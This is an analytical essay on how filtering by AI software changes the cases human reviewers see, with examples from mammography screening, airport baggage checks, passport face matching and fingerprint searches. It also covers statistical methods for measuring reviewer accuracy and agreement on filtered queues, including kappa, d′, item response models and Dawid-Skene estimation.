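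The trial used two kinds of image. ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, which comes from the software's maker, reports 17,333 exams with ordinary digital mammography and 13,968 with tomosynthesis, a technique that builds up a three-dimensional picture from many X-rays. The abstract, which the French Institut national du cancer (2026) reproduces, gives the results separately:

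| | Digital mammography | Tomosynthesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in workload | −62.1% | −65.5% |
| Change in cancers found per 1,000 women | +1.6 | Stable |
| Change in recall rate | +1.3 percentage points | Stable |

Nearly all of the extra cancers and extra recalls came from digital mammography. This is evidence against the idea that the change in case mix caused most of the increases. The filter removed a slightly larger share of tomosynthesis exams than of mammography exams, so prevalence among the remaining tomosynthesis exams should have risen by about as much, yet radiologists found no more cancers and recalled no more women in that group. A better explanation may be that the software helps most with the flat images of digital mammography, in which overlapping tissue can hide a tumour. But at the trial's average rate, ordinary reading would find only about 90 cancers among the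 tomosynthesis exams, so a moderate gain or loss could easily look "stable".

Every woman's exam went through both procedures, so differences between women can't explain the results. Separating the effect of the shorter list from that of the software's support would take another arm, in which radiologists read the shortened list without seeing anything from the software. The extra recalls found around 30 more cancers in around 220 recalls, a yield of 14%, compared with about 13% for ordinary reading. If the radiologists had simply lowered their standard for recall, the extra recalls would probably have had a below-average yield, so the software, the higher proportion of cancers in the shortened list, or both must have helped.

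Many estimates of what filters would do ignore how radiologists would react to them. GEMINI assessed 17 ways of using software in screening, and its main workflow would find 10.4% more cancers with up to 31% less reading. Only one of the 17 ran live, and for the rest de Vries and colleagues recombined decisions that radiologists had made on the full stream. They note that this assumes a change in workload would not affect how well people read. Readers might catch a larger share of cancers on a list where cancer is more common, and a smaller share on a list of likely negatives.

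### A second look at flagged cases

The live part of GEMINI tested a queue of cases where the software and people disagreed. Two radiologists in Aberdeen first read every exam as usual, with a third to settle disagreements, and none of them saw the software's results. If the software recommended a recall and the radiologists had decided against one, a panel of two or three senior readers re-examined the exam with the suspicious regions outlined. The panel had instructions to recall women even for subtle changes that might point to a tumour.

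Of 10,889 exams, 1,345 went to the panel. It recalled 55 women, and 11 of them had cancer. Detected cancers made up 0.8% of the panel's queue, close to the 1.0% in the whole stream. The software had flagged the panel's exams as suspicious, but the first readers had already caught most of the cancers. The panel's recall rate was close to the usual one (4.1% against 4.5%), as was the share of recalled women who had cancer (20% against 21.9%).

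The study does not establish that the panel applied the usual standard, because its queue had the normal prevalence but not the normal difficulty. The first readers had already missed all the cancers in it, and the software had flagged something suspicious in each healthy exam. The instructions also called for a liberal standard, but knowing that colleagues had passed the exams might have encouraged a strict one. The study does show that experienced readers can reject a machine's advice on a large scale. They dismissed 96% of the flagged exams, most of them in under 30 seconds. De Vries and colleagues cannot tell whether the panel dismissed too many, because they do not yet have the three years of follow-up that would reveal missed cancers. Four of the 11 cancers had already been through arbitration in the ordinary process, so earlier readers had noticed something in those exams but passed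 them.

Airports screen checked baggage in a similar way. An explosives-detection machine scans each bag, and an operator examines images of the bags that set off its alarm, a task called alarm resolution. This filter changes the difficulty of the operator's cases much more than the prevalence of bombs. Suppose that one bag in ten million contains a bomb, and that the machine raises the alarm for 95% of bombs and 20% of harmless bags. A bag that sets off the alarm is then almost five times as likely as the average bag to contain a bomb, but the operator would still see a bomb in only about one in two million images. Every image, however, contains something that resembles an explosive closely enough to trigger the machine.

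The experiments on airport screeners described earlier are a poor guide to reviewing cases a machine has selected, because no alarm had singled out the bags. Pesenti and colleagues give a closer hypothetical example, in which software keeps flagging harmless pointed objects, so the screener learns to clear such shapes and eventually misses a dangerous one. The low-prevalence effect would predict this. Yet their volunteers recognised the rare class more often than people with a balanced queue did. But the volunteers had no feedback, whereas operators who send a bag for a hand search find out what was in it. Since the search almost always turns up something harmless, experience should teach them to dismiss more alarms.

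## Judging hard cases without easy ones for comparison

Two-sided routing can make a queue harder without changing its prevalence. Reviewers will make more mistakes on such a queue because its cases are harder. They may also judge the same hard case differently when no easy ones surround it. If they do, their decisions on that case in the unfiltered stream are a poor guide to their decisions in the queue.

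Boudry, Nador and Ramon (2024), in *Determinants of Face Recognition*, measured how much detection fell when cases got harder but prevalence stayed the same. Sixty relatives of one of the researchers learned six men's faces and then looked for them in 90 sets of three photographs. In the first 45 sets, the pictures of the six men differed from the learned ones mainly in lighting or angle. In the last 45, the men might have a beard, glasses or a new hairstyle. One group of 20, for whom half of the sets in each part contained one of the six men, found 66% of the faces in the first part and 41% in the second. Prevalence can't explain the drop, but fading memory might explain some of it, because the harder sets always came last.

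Boudry and colleagues also concluded that people recognise more faces when targets are common. Hit rates averaged 71% in the parts of the test where every set contained one of the six men, and 57% where half did. But when every set contained a target, people could not answer "absent" and had to choose one of the three photographs, so someone who recognised nobody would be right a third of the time. Blind guessing could raise a hit rate of 57% to 71% (57 + 43/3). In the harder part, guessing could raise 41% to 61%, and a group that had to choose scored 60%. These are upper limits, because some failures were wrong choices rather than "absent" answers, but they leave little of the difference to be explained by prevalence.

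### The pull of the preceding case

A reviewer may judge a case as more similar to the previous one than it is, which psychologists call assimilation, or as less similar, which they call contrast.

Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021), in *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, found assimilation in 13 radiologists tested at a conference. On each trial, the radiologist saw a blurred shape, standing in for a lesion, on part of a mammogram for half a second, then adjusted a second shape to match it from memory. The shapes came from a loop of 147, each slightly different from its neighbours. Radiologists' answers shifted about 13% of the way towards the previous shape, so a previous shape ten steps away moved the answer by about 1.3 steps. Their average error was about nine steps. Eleven students showed nearly the same pull. Neither group's answers moved towards the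 next shape, which they had not yet seen, so the result is probably not a quirk of the analysis.

The preceding shape pulled judgments only when the two shapes were similar. In ordinary screening, most exams next to a suspicious one are clearly normal, which should limit the pull. A filter that keeps only ambiguous exams puts similar ones next to each other. *Modeling sequential context effects in diagnostic interpretation of screening mammograms* likewise describes physicians as swayed by the preceding case, particularly when successive images are similar.

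By itself, a 13% pull would reduce accuracy only slightly. Suppose a radiologist's impression of how suspicious an exam looks comes 87% from that exam and 13% from the one before. If the exams arrive in random order and cancers are rare, the previous exam adds a little noise, and d′ falls by only about 1%. The order matters more for individual exams near the cut-off. Matching shapes after a half-second glimpse is also very different from reading a mammogram, as Manassi and colleagues acknowledge.

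Longer viewing may produce contrast instead. Manassi and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had looked at images of fatty breast tissue saw an intermediate image as denser than it was. Contrast also occurs in judgements of text. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes an annotator who noticed giving texts lower scores after several highly subjective ones in a row than after objective ones. That is one person's impression, but the paper cites similar order effects in the labelling of hate speech, emotion and product reviews.

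Contrast matters in a filtered queue because the filter determines which items surround a borderline case. *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021) gives the hypothetical example of workers deciding whether products match the search "paella pan", who are more likely to accept an ordinary saucepan after a run of products unrelated to kitchens than among real paella pans. Similarly, a rude comment probably looks worse after fifty harmless comments than after fifty other rude ones. Under one-sided clearing, contrast should therefore make reviewers more lenient towards borderline cases. Two-sided routing also removes the blatant violations, which make a rude comment look mild, so the net effect could go either way.

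### Losing the reference points

Clear cases also remind reviewers what the category looks like. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) reports experiments in which crowd workers rated items one at a time, placing each in one of ten bands from lowest to highest. In one experiment, the first high-value item came sixth, and workers rated it too highly, probably because they had no similar item to compare it with. An item that beats the five before it can seem to be among the best, even if it is only fairly good.

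Range-frequency effects would work in the same direction, because removing the extremes narrows the range of cases people compare each one against. After two-sided routing, the worst comment left in the queue might start to look blatant.

One-sided clearing could have a different effect. Suppose a reviewer puts the boundary halfway between the typical negative and the typical positive among the cases they see. In the correlated-evidence model with a correlation of 0.5, clearing the low-scoring cases would move this midpoint from 1 to about 1.45 on the reviewer's scale. The reviewer would then miss 23% of the positives in the queue instead of 11%, and falsely flag 22% of the negatives instead of 39%. Removing the cases at both ends would leave the midpoint at 1. The experiments on moles and blood cells suggest that whether reviewers' boundaries follow the cases they see probably depends on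 how firmly training has fixed those boundaries.

### Lookalikes

Software that searches a database for a person selects non-matches that resemble that person. In the Australian passport office, face recognition software compares each new application photograph with the passport photographs on file and shows staff a list of the closest faces. If the applicant already has a passport under another name, the application is probably fraudulent. Most lists contain no match, so staff spend most of their time looking at strangers who resemble the applicant.

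White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested 36 students on 300 of these lists. Each list had eight faces, which the software had picked from more than a million. Half of the lists included an earlier photograph of the applicant, taken almost ten years before on average for adults. The students gave the right answer on 45% of the lists for adults, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. Answering "no match" every time would have been right on 50% of the lists but would have caught no fraud.

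In an older experiment that White and colleagues cite, people made errors on 30% of line-ups of ten faces, with photographs taken minutes apart. Ageing explains part of the difference because it makes matches harder to recognise, but it can't explain the mistakes on lists that did not include the applicant, which were also common. White and colleagues attribute those mistakes to the software, which searched a huge database for lookalikes. People had chosen the faces for the earlier line-ups from much smaller collections.

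A rough calculation shows how much the size of the database matters. It assumes that the software's likeness scores follow one bell curve for pairs of different people and another, equally wide, for two photographs of the same person. In a benchmark test with 1.6 million police photographs, the software put the right face among its top eight about 90% of the time, which requires the averages of the two curves to be about 5.7 standard deviations apart, a very large d′. But among 1.6 million strangers, about eight will by chance score at least 4.4 standard deviations above the strangers' average, only 1.3 below a typical true match. In a database of 1,000 people, the eighth-closest stranger would score about 2.4, leaving a gap of 3.3. Real scores may not follow bell curves so far from the average, but a larger database will contain closer lookalikes whatever the shape of the curve.

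Long lists also give reviewers more chances to make a mistake. A reviewer who correctly rejects each lookalike 92% of the time will get through a list of eight without a false match only about half the time.

An unplanned comparison in the study also suggests that a larger pool yields closer lookalikes. In White and colleagues' second experiment, people were right on 52% of the lists for non-Caucasian applicants and 48% of those for Caucasian applicants. White and colleagues raise the possibility that the software found closer lookalikes for Caucasian applicants because about three quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian.

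The second experiment compared three groups on lists like these, half of which again contained a match. The 24 passport officers who routinely check such lists were right on 48%, the same as 48 untrained people. Seven specialist facial examiners were right on 69%. Longer-serving officers were no more accurate. Officers check about 60 lists a day, and White and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 in 400 applications is fraudulent. Even if every fraud left a match in the database, an officer would see a true match only about once in seven working days. Officers therefore get a lot of practice with lookalikes but see few examples of true matches.

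The examiners did better because they mistook a lookalike for the right person much less often. They wrongly answered "no match" about as often as everyone else. Only seven examiners took part, so the size of their advantage is uncertain, and White and colleagues could not tell whether it came from natural ability, training or working alongside other specialists who gave them feedback.

Fingerprint examiners also work from candidates that software has selected, and in 2010 Dror and Mnookin discussed the risks of automated fingerprint databases in forensic science. Suppose that one stranger's print in 100,000 resembles a crime-scene print very closely. If detectives have a single suspect for other reasons, a resemblance that close is strong evidence against that person. If software searches ten million prints, about 100 strangers' prints will be just as close, and the examiner will see the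 closest of them. The examiner should therefore demand much more similarity from a print found by a search than from the print of a suspect whom detectives had already identified.

Reviewers can also struggle when software sends them a comparison without a verdict, as automatic passport gates do when they can't match a traveller to a passport photograph. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* reports three experiments that included pairs of faces labelled "unresolved". On these pairs, people correctly accepted 74–88% of the matches but detected only 40–69% of the mismatches. They generally did even worse when a label gave the wrong answer.

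### Confidence on hard cases

A reviewer who is wrong about a hard case may still avoid an error by feeling unsure and asking a colleague. The hard-easy effect, people's tendency to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, weakens this safeguard. On hard questions, for example, a person might say they are 75% sure of answers that are right only 60% of the time.

In an experiment reported in *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI*, people could pass images to an AI system. They passed on the wrong images, even when they put effort into choosing, because they often misjudged the difficulty of hard images. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, by Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, similarly found that people and AI did better together when the AI delegated work to people, but not when people delegated work to the AI. A reviewer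 deciding which cases to refer to a senior colleague faces much the same problem.

Part of the hard-easy effect may be a statistical artefact. Suppose half of a reviewer's cases are easy and half are hard, and she is right on 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. If she can't tell them apart, she might say she is 75% sure every time. A researcher who later sorts the cases by difficulty will find her 15 points overconfident on the hard ones and 15 points underconfident on the easy ones, even though she judged her overall accuracy correctly. If the researcher defines hard cases as the ones she got wrong most often, bad luck will make some cases look harder than they are and exaggerate the effect. The limits of the confidence scale also contribute, because nobody can be overconfident about a question that everyone gets right.

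This objection concerns the cause of the effect and makes little difference to a manager. If a filter removes the easy half of the cases and the reviewer still reports 75% confidence, she will be overconfident by 15 points across her queue. A rule requiring her to consult a colleague whenever she was less than 70% sure would never apply. Feedback on her errors could correct her confidence, but in many queues it comes late or not at all.

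### When a queue of hard cases suits people

Cases that are hard for software can be easy for people. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 196 online participants to sort 20 distorted photographs into 16 classes, such as dog, airplane and truck. One group received a random selection, and two received images that a model had chosen to hand over to people. Only one of those two groups knew about the model.

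| Images participants received | Right answers | Task satisfaction (1–5) | Confidence in own ability (1–7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random selection | 67.1% | 3.35 | 4.63 |
| Handed over, participants told | 84.5% | 3.65 | 5.29 |
| Handed over, participants not told | 83.7% | 3.62 | 5.37 |

Like Compare Confidence in the study by Pesenti's team, the model handed over the images that it predicted people would classify better than it could, rather than images that people find hard. These results therefore don't contradict the idea that a filtered queue makes people's work harder, though they seem to. The model alone would have been right on only 60% of the images it handed over. Its accuracy on all the images was 75.8%, and the combined accuracy of people and model was 80.0%. These figures imply that it handed over about a sixth of the images. If people's 84.5% accuracy on that sixth would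 have been the same in any mix of images, they would have been right on only about 64% of the rest.

So the participants probably did better because they got images that suited them. The experiment does not show that anyone judged a given image better in a filtered queue than in a random one. Showing this would require comparing the two groups on the same images.

Hemmer and colleagues attribute the improvement to self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to do a task. In their statistical model, it accounts for all of the gain in satisfaction and part of the gain in accuracy. But participants rated their ability after sorting the images, and easier images would make people both more accurate and more confident. One of the three satisfaction questions asked how satisfied participants were with their performance, so the answers partly reflected whether they thought they had done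 well.

The confidence ratings offer some evidence on the hard-easy effect. Accuracy was about 1.4 standard deviations higher in the group that knew about the model than in the group with random images, but confidence was only 0.6 standard deviations higher. The hard-easy effect would predict this smaller change in confidence. Ratings on a seven-point scale are not probabilities, though, so they can't show whether anyone was overconfident.

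A queue of hard cases is most likely to suit people when the filter selects cases based on their abilities as well as its own uncertainty. An image distorted by noise may confuse a classifier but still look like a dog to a person. A pair of similar faces can confuse both, and sending them to a person then achieves little unless that person has unusual skill, as the facial examiners did. A filter that defers based only on its own uncertainty can't distinguish these two situations.

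People's enjoyment of the work also matters. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, asked 800 people to act as managers and assign projects to either a human worker or an AI system. The participants knew how accurate each would be and how much the worker would enjoy the project compared with other work. For the 200 who weren't told how important a project was, it took about 35 points of enjoyment, on a scale that ran up to 100, to outweigh a 10-point difference in accuracy. The other 600 were told whether the stakes were low, medium or high, and the figure rose from about 30 points at low stakes to about 61 at high stakes. Managers who reason this way would give reviewers' enjoyment much more weight in a queue of product photographs than in a queue of mammograms.

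## Measuring reviewers' accuracy on a filtered queue

Suppose a reviewer is right on 99% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones. If 90% of the cases she sees are easy, her overall accuracy is 97.1%. If a filter then clears most of the easy cases, so that only 20% of her queue is easy, her overall accuracy drops to 83.8%, even though she judges each case as she would have before.

A reviewer who is right on 99% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones makes 29 errors in a stream of 900 easy cases and 100 hard ones, an error rate of 2.9%. If a filter correctly clears 875 of the easy cases, she makes about 20 errors on the remaining 125. Her error rate rises to 16.2%, although she makes fewer errors in total. She also looks worse than a weaker colleague who reviews the unfiltered stream. A colleague who is right on 97% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones scores 94.3% there, while she scores 83.8% on the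 filtered queue.

The change in mix can also hide a real decline in a reviewer's accuracy. If she became tired and got only 70% of the hard cases right, she would score 75.8% on the queue. A manager would see a fall of 21 points but could not tell that 13 came from the filter and 8 from the reviewer.

### The spectrum effect

Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests. A test's sensitivity and specificity vary with the kinds of patient who take it, which is called the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, credit Ransohoff and Feinstein with first describing it. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests* (1978), Ransohoff and Feinstein asked why many initially promising tests had proved worthless, and partly blamed studies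 that included too narrow a range of patients with and without the disease.

Tests make most of their errors on people close to the threshold. A small measurement error can change the diagnosis of someone whose blood sugar is just above the threshold for diabetes, but not of someone far above it. Sensitivity therefore depends on how many of the people with the disease are near the threshold. Usher-Smith and colleagues simulated this by shifting a population's average while keeping the threshold and the measurement error the same. As the disease became rarer, sensitivity fell and specificity rose, and each varied by about 30%.

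They also give the hypothetical example of a family doctor choosing a test for bacterial infection. One study compares hospital patients who have an infection with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and reports a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. Another tests the general population and reports 72% and 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, a positive result would be right 78% of the time based on the first study's figures and 50% based on the second's.

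Reviews of published studies show that such variation is common. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review that found a significant association between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity in about a third of 23 meta-analyses. On average, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points for each one-point rise in prevalence. In a larger set of 6,909 diagnostic studies from 92 Cochrane reviews, the quarter with the highest prevalence had 1.47 times the odds of detecting a positive and 0.47 times the odds of correctly clearing a negative, compared with the quarter with the lowest. For a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity at low prevalence, those odds ratios imply about 85% and 81% at high prevalence. The studies come from different clinics with different patients, so they don't show that prevalence itself caused the differences.

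A filter can raise sensitivity and lower specificity without any change in the readers, as Bernstein and colleagues' counts of old readings show. Reviewers who became more willing to call a case positive because positives were more common would produce the same pattern, so a manager who saw it after installing a filter could not tell whether reviewers had changed their standard.

Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010), in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, make a similar point about screening trials in which one test follows another. They model a trial in which women have an MRI scan after a negative mammogram. Mammography finds 69% of cancers, MRI alone would find 86%, and both miss 9%. MRI therefore finds 22 of every 31 cancers that mammography misses, or 71%. Its apparent sensitivity is 15 points lower than it would be alone because mammography has already removed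 many of the easy-to-find cancers. One-sided clearing tends to raise a reviewer's apparent sensitivity instead, because the positives it leaves are easier.

### Agreement between reviewers

When nobody knows the right answers, a manager can still check how often two reviewers agree. Raw agreement is high whenever positives are rare, because two people who nearly always answer "negative" will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa tries to correct for this:

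κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two reviewers would give the same answer if each gave their usual share of "positive" answers at random. Suppose both have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% at any prevalence. If 0.5% of cases are positive, each reviewer flags 10.4% of cases, mostly by mistake. Chance agreement is then 0.104² + 0.896², or 81.4%, and kappa is only 0.03. The second row uses the 8.3% prevalence that one-sided clearing produced in the earlier worked example.

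| Prevalence | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | When one flags a case, the other does too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 82% | 81% | 0.03 | 13% |
| 8.3% | 82% | 72% | 0.35 | 46% |
| 50% | 82% | 50% | 0.64 | 82% |

Kappa becomes ten times as large when the filter is introduced, although the reviewers' skill stays the same. A manager might attribute the increase to a training course held at the same time.

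*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect with real data. Two vets examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided whether each eye was healthy enough for breeding. They agreed on 53 eyes (88%), but kappa was 0.18 because 52 of those agreements were passes. When Kowalska and colleagues changed the data to 27 agreed passes and 26 agreed failures, keeping the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

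Several alternatives to kappa depend less on prevalence. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend one called AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the two reviewers in the table, AC1 is 0.78 at 0.5% prevalence, 0.75 at 8.3% and 0.64 at 50%. AC1 varies less than kappa, but the 0.78 at 0.5% prevalence doesn't show that the second reviewer would confirm only 13% of the first one's flags.

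Zec and colleagues' own data have the same problem. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. AC1 was 0.88 and kappa was 0.04. One evaluator put no trials in the rare "community" category, and the other two put four and six there. All three agreed on 48 trials, so each of the other nine must have received at least one "community" vote, and only one can have received two. The low kappa correctly indicated a problem here. Measuring agreement on each answer separately is more informative, and Kowalska and colleagues also recommend it. Their vets' agreement was 94% on passes and 22% on failures.

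Agreement with other reviewers is also different from accuracy. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* distinguishes validity, which is agreement with a known right answer, from reliability, which is agreement between raters. Suppose a manager marks a reviewer against a senior colleague who is right on 70% of the hard cases. A reviewer who was always right would match the senior only 70% of the time, and one who was as accurate as the senior but made independent errors would match 58% of the time. But if the same features mislead both of them, they could agree on nearly every case, including the ones they get wrong. A harder queue makes both problems more likely.

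When a decision has no right answer apart from what qualified people decide, agreement measures consistency, meaning the chance that another reviewer would treat the same comment the same way. A realistic target is how often senior reviewers agree with each other on the same cases. If senior reviewers agree on 75% of the queue, a new reviewer who agrees with them on 74% has little left to correct.

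### Separating skill from standard and difficulty

If a programme knows the right answers, d′ (discriminability) and c (the criterion) are more informative than the percentage correct. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of positives and raises false alarms on 10% of negatives, then later catches 90% and raises false alarms on 20%. At 2% prevalence, the percentage correct falls from 90% to 80%, which looks like a serious decline. But d′ is 2.1 both times, and c moves from 0.2 to −0.2. The reviewer has only become more willing to flag cases, which may be what the programme wants. However, d′ also depends on how hard the cases are, so it isn't a fair way to compare accuracy on the stream and the queue.

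Item response theory, the statistical study of tests, has a way to allow for difficulty. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, treat people who label data as test takers and the cases as questions. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer depends only on the reviewer's ability, θ, and the case's difficulty, β:

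P(right) = σ(θ − β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The reviewer at the start of this section is right on 99% of easy cases, so her ability exceeds their difficulty by 4.6. She is right on 80% of hard cases, where the gap is 1.4. Setting the average of the two difficulties to 0 gives easy cases a difficulty of −1.6, hard cases a difficulty of 1.6, and the reviewer an ability of 3. Her ability would still be 3 if she saw only the filtered queue. A reviewer with an ability of 2 would score 93.6% on the stream and 67.3% on the queue. The two reviewers' scores differ by 3.5 percentage points on the stream and 16.5 on the queue, so hard cases make it easier to see which reviewer is better.

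More detailed versions relax some of the model's assumptions. The full formula in the three-parameter model is

P(right) = g + (1 − g) × σ(α(θ − β))

Here α is the case's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong reviewers from weak ones, and g is the chance that a very weak reviewer guesses correctly. All these versions assume that one number describes a reviewer's ability, so a case that is harder for one person is harder for everyone, apart from differences in α. They also ignore the reviewer's standard, so someone who answers "negative" to almost everything would appear highly able on a queue with few positives. Wullschleger and colleagues propose a version that adjusts ability separately for each type of case, so it can represent a reviewer as better at recognising negatives than positives.

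Radiology researchers have estimated case difficulty with both item response models and simpler measures. *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example* describes Rasch scores for children's X-rays, in which readers got credit for an abnormal case only if they also marked the right region. In *Global Radiomic Features from Mammography for Predicting Difficult-To-Interpret Normal Cases*, the difficulty of each normal mammogram is the share of its readers who reported cancer. That share is easy to calculate, but it depends on who read the exam, so cases that happened to go to the weakest readers would look harder than they are.

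### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

The Rasch model needs to know which answers are right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate observers' error rates when the truth is unavailable. Each reviewer has a table of probabilities, one for each combination of true class and answer. With two classes, the table amounts to the reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. If several people review the same case, the chance that its true class is k is proportional to

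(prevalence of class k) × (product, over reviewers, of the chance that each would give their answer if the class were k)

The method starts with a guess at each case's true class, such as the majority vote. It estimates each reviewer's table and the prevalence from those classes, then uses the formula to update the chance that each case is positive. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the equations for both steps.

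A majority vote can be unreliable when positives are rare. If two of three reviewers flag a case and the third does not, and each has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, their answers multiply the odds that the case is positive by 9 × 9 ÷ 9 = 9. The chance that it is positive is then only 4% at the stream's prevalence of 0.5%, and 45% at the queue's prevalence of 8.3%, so calling it positive would be more likely wrong than right in both.

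According to *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), the Dawid-Skene model assumes that reviewers behave the same way throughout, that their errors are independent once the true class is known, and that their answers depend on a case only through its class. The last assumption means all positives are equally hard, and so are all negatives. For this reason, *HITSnDIFFs* (2024) describes the model as unsuitable where every question can be different, as in a student test.

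A filtered queue makes all of these assumptions less plausible. If a lookalike fools each reviewer 80% of the time, three reviewers will all be wrong about it 51% of the time. The model would then probably treat the wrong answer as the truth and lower its accuracy estimate for a fourth reviewer who got it right. If reviewers' standards shift after the filter arrives, a single table for each reviewer would average their old and new standards.

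The GLAD model estimates reviewers' ability, case difficulty and the true classes together. It sets the chance of a right answer at σ(ability × easiness), so anyone with positive ability is right at least half the time, however hard the case. The Rasch model allows the chance to fall below half, which suits lookalikes better. Wullschleger and colleagues fitted standard item response models to six datasets without the right answers, then compared the estimates with those from models that had the answers. The estimates of ability and difficulty agreed closely on most datasets but were less reliable for models with more parameters.

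The Rasch model fits the answers equally well if every true class and the sign of every ability and difficulty are reversed. The answers alone therefore can't show whether the reviewers are mostly right or mostly wrong, however many answers there are. Wullschleger and colleagues deal with this by starting from the majority vote, which works as long as the majority is usually right. That can't be assumed for every queue, since the passport officers in White and colleagues' experiment were right on only 48% of their lists.

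### Reading the same cases before and after

Testing reviewers on a fixed panel of cases with known answers relies less on statistical models. Reviewers read the panel before the filter is in use and again some months later. Because the cases are the same both times, a change in d′ can't come from a change in difficulty. *Using Radiomics-Based Machine Learning to Create Targeted Test Sets* describes a set that could be used this way, with 20 cancers and 40 cancer-free mammograms that two groups of radiologists read independently.

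Reusing the same cases works better than finding others of similar difficulty. *A machine learning model based on readers' characteristics to predict their performances* reports that its researchers could not match test sets for difficulty after the fact, so they relied on ratings from five radiologists whose results were also in the data.

The programme should draw the panel from the whole stream and record which cases the filter would have passed on, so that it can compare reviewers' performance on those cases with their performance on the rest. Some reviewers should stay on the unfiltered stream throughout, because changes caused by experience or new equipment might otherwise be mistaken for effects of the filter. The gap between readings must be long enough for reviewers to forget the cases. The Karolinska radiologists waited at least six weeks.

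A panel that is one third cancers may also make reviewers more liberal, as the cancer-rich session in Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe's experiment seems to have done, so c would reflect the panel rather than their daily work. A separate test session can track discriminability, but measuring the standard reviewers apply at work requires putting the test cases into their normal queue.

### Where the right answers come from

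The answers for a panel can come from a biopsy, from later events or from experts who discuss each case, a process called adjudication. In the mammogram set, biopsies confirmed the 20 cancers, while at least two senior radiologists and two years of negative screening confirmed the 40 cancer-free exams. Whoever decides the answer should not know what the reviewer said. Ransohoff and Feinstein warn that a test's performance looks better than it is if its result influences the final diagnosis.

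Checking only the flagged cases leaves missed cases uncounted. In Ringham and colleagues' MRI example, only 10% of the cancers missed by both mammography and MRI were ever found, so MRI's apparent sensitivity after a negative mammogram would be 96%, although the true figure is 71%. They also cite a trial in which 81 of 335 cancers were found only because researchers had planned follow-up beyond the usual year. A test that found 200 of those cancers would have had an apparent sensitivity of 79% without the extra follow-up and 60% with it.

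A review programme can reduce this error by adjudicating separate random samples of the cases reviewers did not flag and the cases the filter cleared. This takes a lot of work because misses are rare. If 1 in 200 unflagged cases is a missed positive, adjudicators would have to check about 2,000 cases to find ten.

Adjudicators will also disagree about some cases. Dropping those cases, as Pesenti and colleagues did with the most disputed galaxy images, makes the answer key more reliable but removes many of the hardest cases, so reviewers appear more accurate than they are on the real queue. A programme could instead keep the disputed cases, report them separately and measure how consistently reviewers decide them.

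### How many known positives are enough

If a reviewer misses 20 of 100 known positives, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 13% to 29%. A second reviewer who misses 28 could easily be just as good. The programme would need about 400 known positives to halve the width of the interval.

Reviewers see few positives in their ordinary work. A radiologist who reads 5,000 screening exams in a year, with cancer in 6 per 1,000, sees about 30 cancers. If she misses 6, the 95% confidence interval for her miss rate runs from 10% to 37%, which is too wide to identify any but the very worst readers.

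To have an 80% chance of detecting that a filter reduced misses from 30% to 20%, a programme needs about 290 positives in each period. Finding that many requires adjudicating a stream of 58,000 cases at 0.5% prevalence, or about 3,500 cases in a queue at 8.3% prevalence.

A fixed panel needs fewer positives because each case is compared with itself. The comparison depends on how many cases changed from missed to found, or the reverse. Suppose a reviewer finds 80 of 100 positives before the filter and 86 after, with ten newly found and four newly missed. If the filter made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still happen about 18% of the time. Adding reviewers reduces the uncertainty from sampling reviewers but not the uncertainty from sampling cases. The 36 radiologists who read the 60-exam set made 720 readings of cancers, all from the same 20 women.

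### Simulations that assume an unchanged reader

Because good measurements need so many cases, researchers often estimate a filter's effect from existing readings. Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019), in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, combined nine earlier studies in which 101 radiologists had read 2,652 mammograms, 653 of them with cancer. Software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. For each possible threshold, the researchers replaced the radiologists' scores for mammograms at or below it with the lowest possible score, as if the filter had cleared them. They left the other scores unchanged.

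A threshold of 5 cut the reading by 47% but removed 7% of the cancers from the queue, and a threshold of 2 cut it by 17% and removed 1%. The radiologists' average area under the curve changed by less than 1% at every threshold up to 8. At a threshold of 9, it fell by 2%, and the researchers could no longer rule out a loss larger than their acceptable limit of 0.05.

The simulation is a reasonable way to count the cancers a filter would clear, but it can't show how well radiologists would read the queue. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed "invariance in human behavior". They thought the higher share of cancers might help radiologists find more of them, and suggested that a programme could also lower its recall threshold.

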